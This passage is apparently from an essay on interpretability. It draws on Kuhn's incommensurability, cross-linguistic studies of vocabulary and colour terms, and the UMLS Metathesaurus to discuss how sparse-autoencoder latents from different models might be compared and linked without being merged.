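| Earth | no | yes |

Ptolemy's and Copernicus's kinds of "planet" include five of the same bodies, but neither kind contains the other, so a single classification can't include both. Kuhn concluded that "planets travel around the sun" can't be stated in Ptolemy's terms. People can learn both classifications, but they must keep track of which one they are using. Someone who combined Ptolemy's statement that planets travel around the earth with Copernicus's claim that the earth is a planet would infer that the earth travels around itself.

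Writing "Ptolemaic planet" and "Copernican planet" and listing the members of each seems an easy way to avoid this. Kuhn allowed people to add words from an older vocabulary, but only if they kept them strictly apart from the rest. Davidson pointed out that Kuhn described the old science very well in modern English. Kuhn could reply that explaining a statement isn't the same as translating it, but that reply depends on how strict a translation has to be. Wang (2002), in *Taxonomy, truth-value gaps and incommensurability*, calls Kuhn's notion of untranslatability ill defined and tries to reconstruct his view with a theory of when statements are true or false.

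Kuhn's argument is most convincing as an objection to merging two classifications. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes the problem as a local failure that occurs when two sets of mutually exclusive categories sort the same objects differently. Features usually aren't mutually exclusive, so a merged flat list can include both "tennis" and "injury". The conflict would arise in a tree, or in a dictionary that allowed only one latent to be active at a time.

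Feature absorption can produce a similar conflict even when several latents are active. In one dictionary, the latent for "short" may fire on that word in place of the latent for words starting with S, so the two behave like separate kinds. In another dictionary, the latent for words starting with S might fire on "short" as well. The two dictionaries' latents for words starting with S could then have the same label but cover different words, much as "planet" covered different bodies before and after Copernicus.

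Kuhn noticed that scientific specialties tend to develop their own vocabularies, with no common language that can express everything in any two of them. He reluctantly came to believe that this helped science, because specialized vocabularies let researchers solve a wider range of problems.

### What human languages have in common

Linguists have tested how far vocabularies agree by comparing languages. In the 1950s, Morris Swadesh compiled lists of one or two hundred basic meanings, such as "water", "two" and "die", to estimate how closely languages were related. These lists don't show that every language has the same concepts, because the linguist looks for the nearest word to each meaning, much as Network Dissection gives a unit the best label on its list. For example, "hand" is on Swadesh's list of 100, but 228 of the 617 languages compared in the *World Atlas of Language Structures*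 use the same word for the hand and the arm.

Anna Wierzbicka and Cliff Goddard make a stronger claim, in the spirit of Leibniz's list of simple concepts. They propose about 65 semantic primes, including "I", "someone", "good", "want" and "because", which they hold every language can express and people can use to define other words. The list has since grown from the 14 Wierzbicka began with in 1972.

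Critics object that the claim is hard to test. A prime can correspond to different words in different contexts, or to only one of the meanings of an ambiguous word. Daniel Everett has argued that Pirahã, a language of the Amazon, has no word for "all", which is one of the primes. A defender can answer that some Pirahã expression has "all" as one of its meanings. To settle the dispute, the two sides would have to agree on how to translate that expression, which is what they disagree about.

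Colours are easier to compare because linguists can show everyone the same samples. Brent Berlin and Paul Kay argued in *Basic Color Terms* (1969) that languages draw their basic colour words from a common set of 11 categories. Researchers for the World Color Survey later showed 330 colour chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages. Kay and Terry Regier found in 2003 that the centres of these languages' colour categories clustered in similar places much more than expected by chance.

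The boundaries vary more. Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, has one word, *nol*, for blue and most greens, and another, *wor*, for yellow, orange, brown and some yellowish greens. English "green" overlaps both without containing either, which is the kind of overlap Kuhn described. Researchers can still compare the two vocabularies, without choosing between them, by recording which chips each word covers. They could do the same for latents by recording which texts in a fixed collection activate each one, and could then compare two entries without deciding whether their labels were synonyms.

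Bill Thompson, Seán Roberts and Gary Lupyan (2020) compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. They used patterns of word use in large collections of text to find each word's neighbours in meaning, then measured whether its translations had matching neighbours. The neighbours matched best for words for numbers, quantities and family relations, and much less well for words for natural kinds, common actions and artefacts. Matches were closer between languages whose speakers lived near each other or had similar cultures.

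The low agreement for natural kinds does not rule out that the categories come from the world, because the method measures associations as well as reference. The words for "dog" in two languages could apply to the same animals and still have different neighbours if one group of speakers keeps dogs as pets and the other uses them for hunting. Comparisons of the geometry of latents have the same limitation.

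### Linking medical vocabularies without merging them

Medicine has many vocabularies because hospitals, insurers, laboratories and librarians need different things from them. The US National Library of Medicine links nearly 200 of these vocabularies, including Medical Subject Headings, instead of trying to replace them with one. It does this through the Metathesaurus, a database in its Unified Medical Language System (UMLS). The Metathesaurus groups the vocabularies' terms into more than three million concepts, each with its own identifier.

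The Metathesaurus gives terms with the same meaning a single identifier. "Atrial fibrillation", a disturbance of the heartbeat, shares its identifier with the older name "auricular fibrillation". An ambiguous word can belong to several concepts. "Cold" can mean a low temperature, the common cold or, as an abbreviation, chronic obstructive lung disease. The Metathesaurus also keeps each vocabulary's own hierarchy, so the same disease can appear under different headings in two vocabularies.

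The links contain mistakes, such as separate identifiers for terms that mean the same thing or a shared identifier for terms that don't. Keeping every hierarchy can also produce circles, where one vocabulary puts a first concept under a second and another does the reverse. Ernesto Jiménez-Ruiz and colleagues (2011) combined the logical definitions in several large vocabularies with the links from a 2009 release of the Metathesaurus. The combination had many unintended consequences, including categories that couldn't have any members. A category can end up this way if, for example, one vocabulary's definitions rule out an organ being a disease and a bad link classifies the category as both.

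A similar arrangement for features would let each dictionary keep its own latents, labels and hierarchy, and a separate file would link the latents to shared identifiers. Each link would need to record how the latents are related, because one latent might be active on the same texts as another but affect the output differently, or might be active on only some of the other's texts. If links only meant "the same", small differences would also accumulate from one link to the next, as with the three latents at 0, 45 and 90 degrees.

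Researchers could run the same million texts through every linked model and automatically flag any linked latents that weren't active together. The editors of the Metathesaurus don't have this advantage and mostly have to compare names and definitions.
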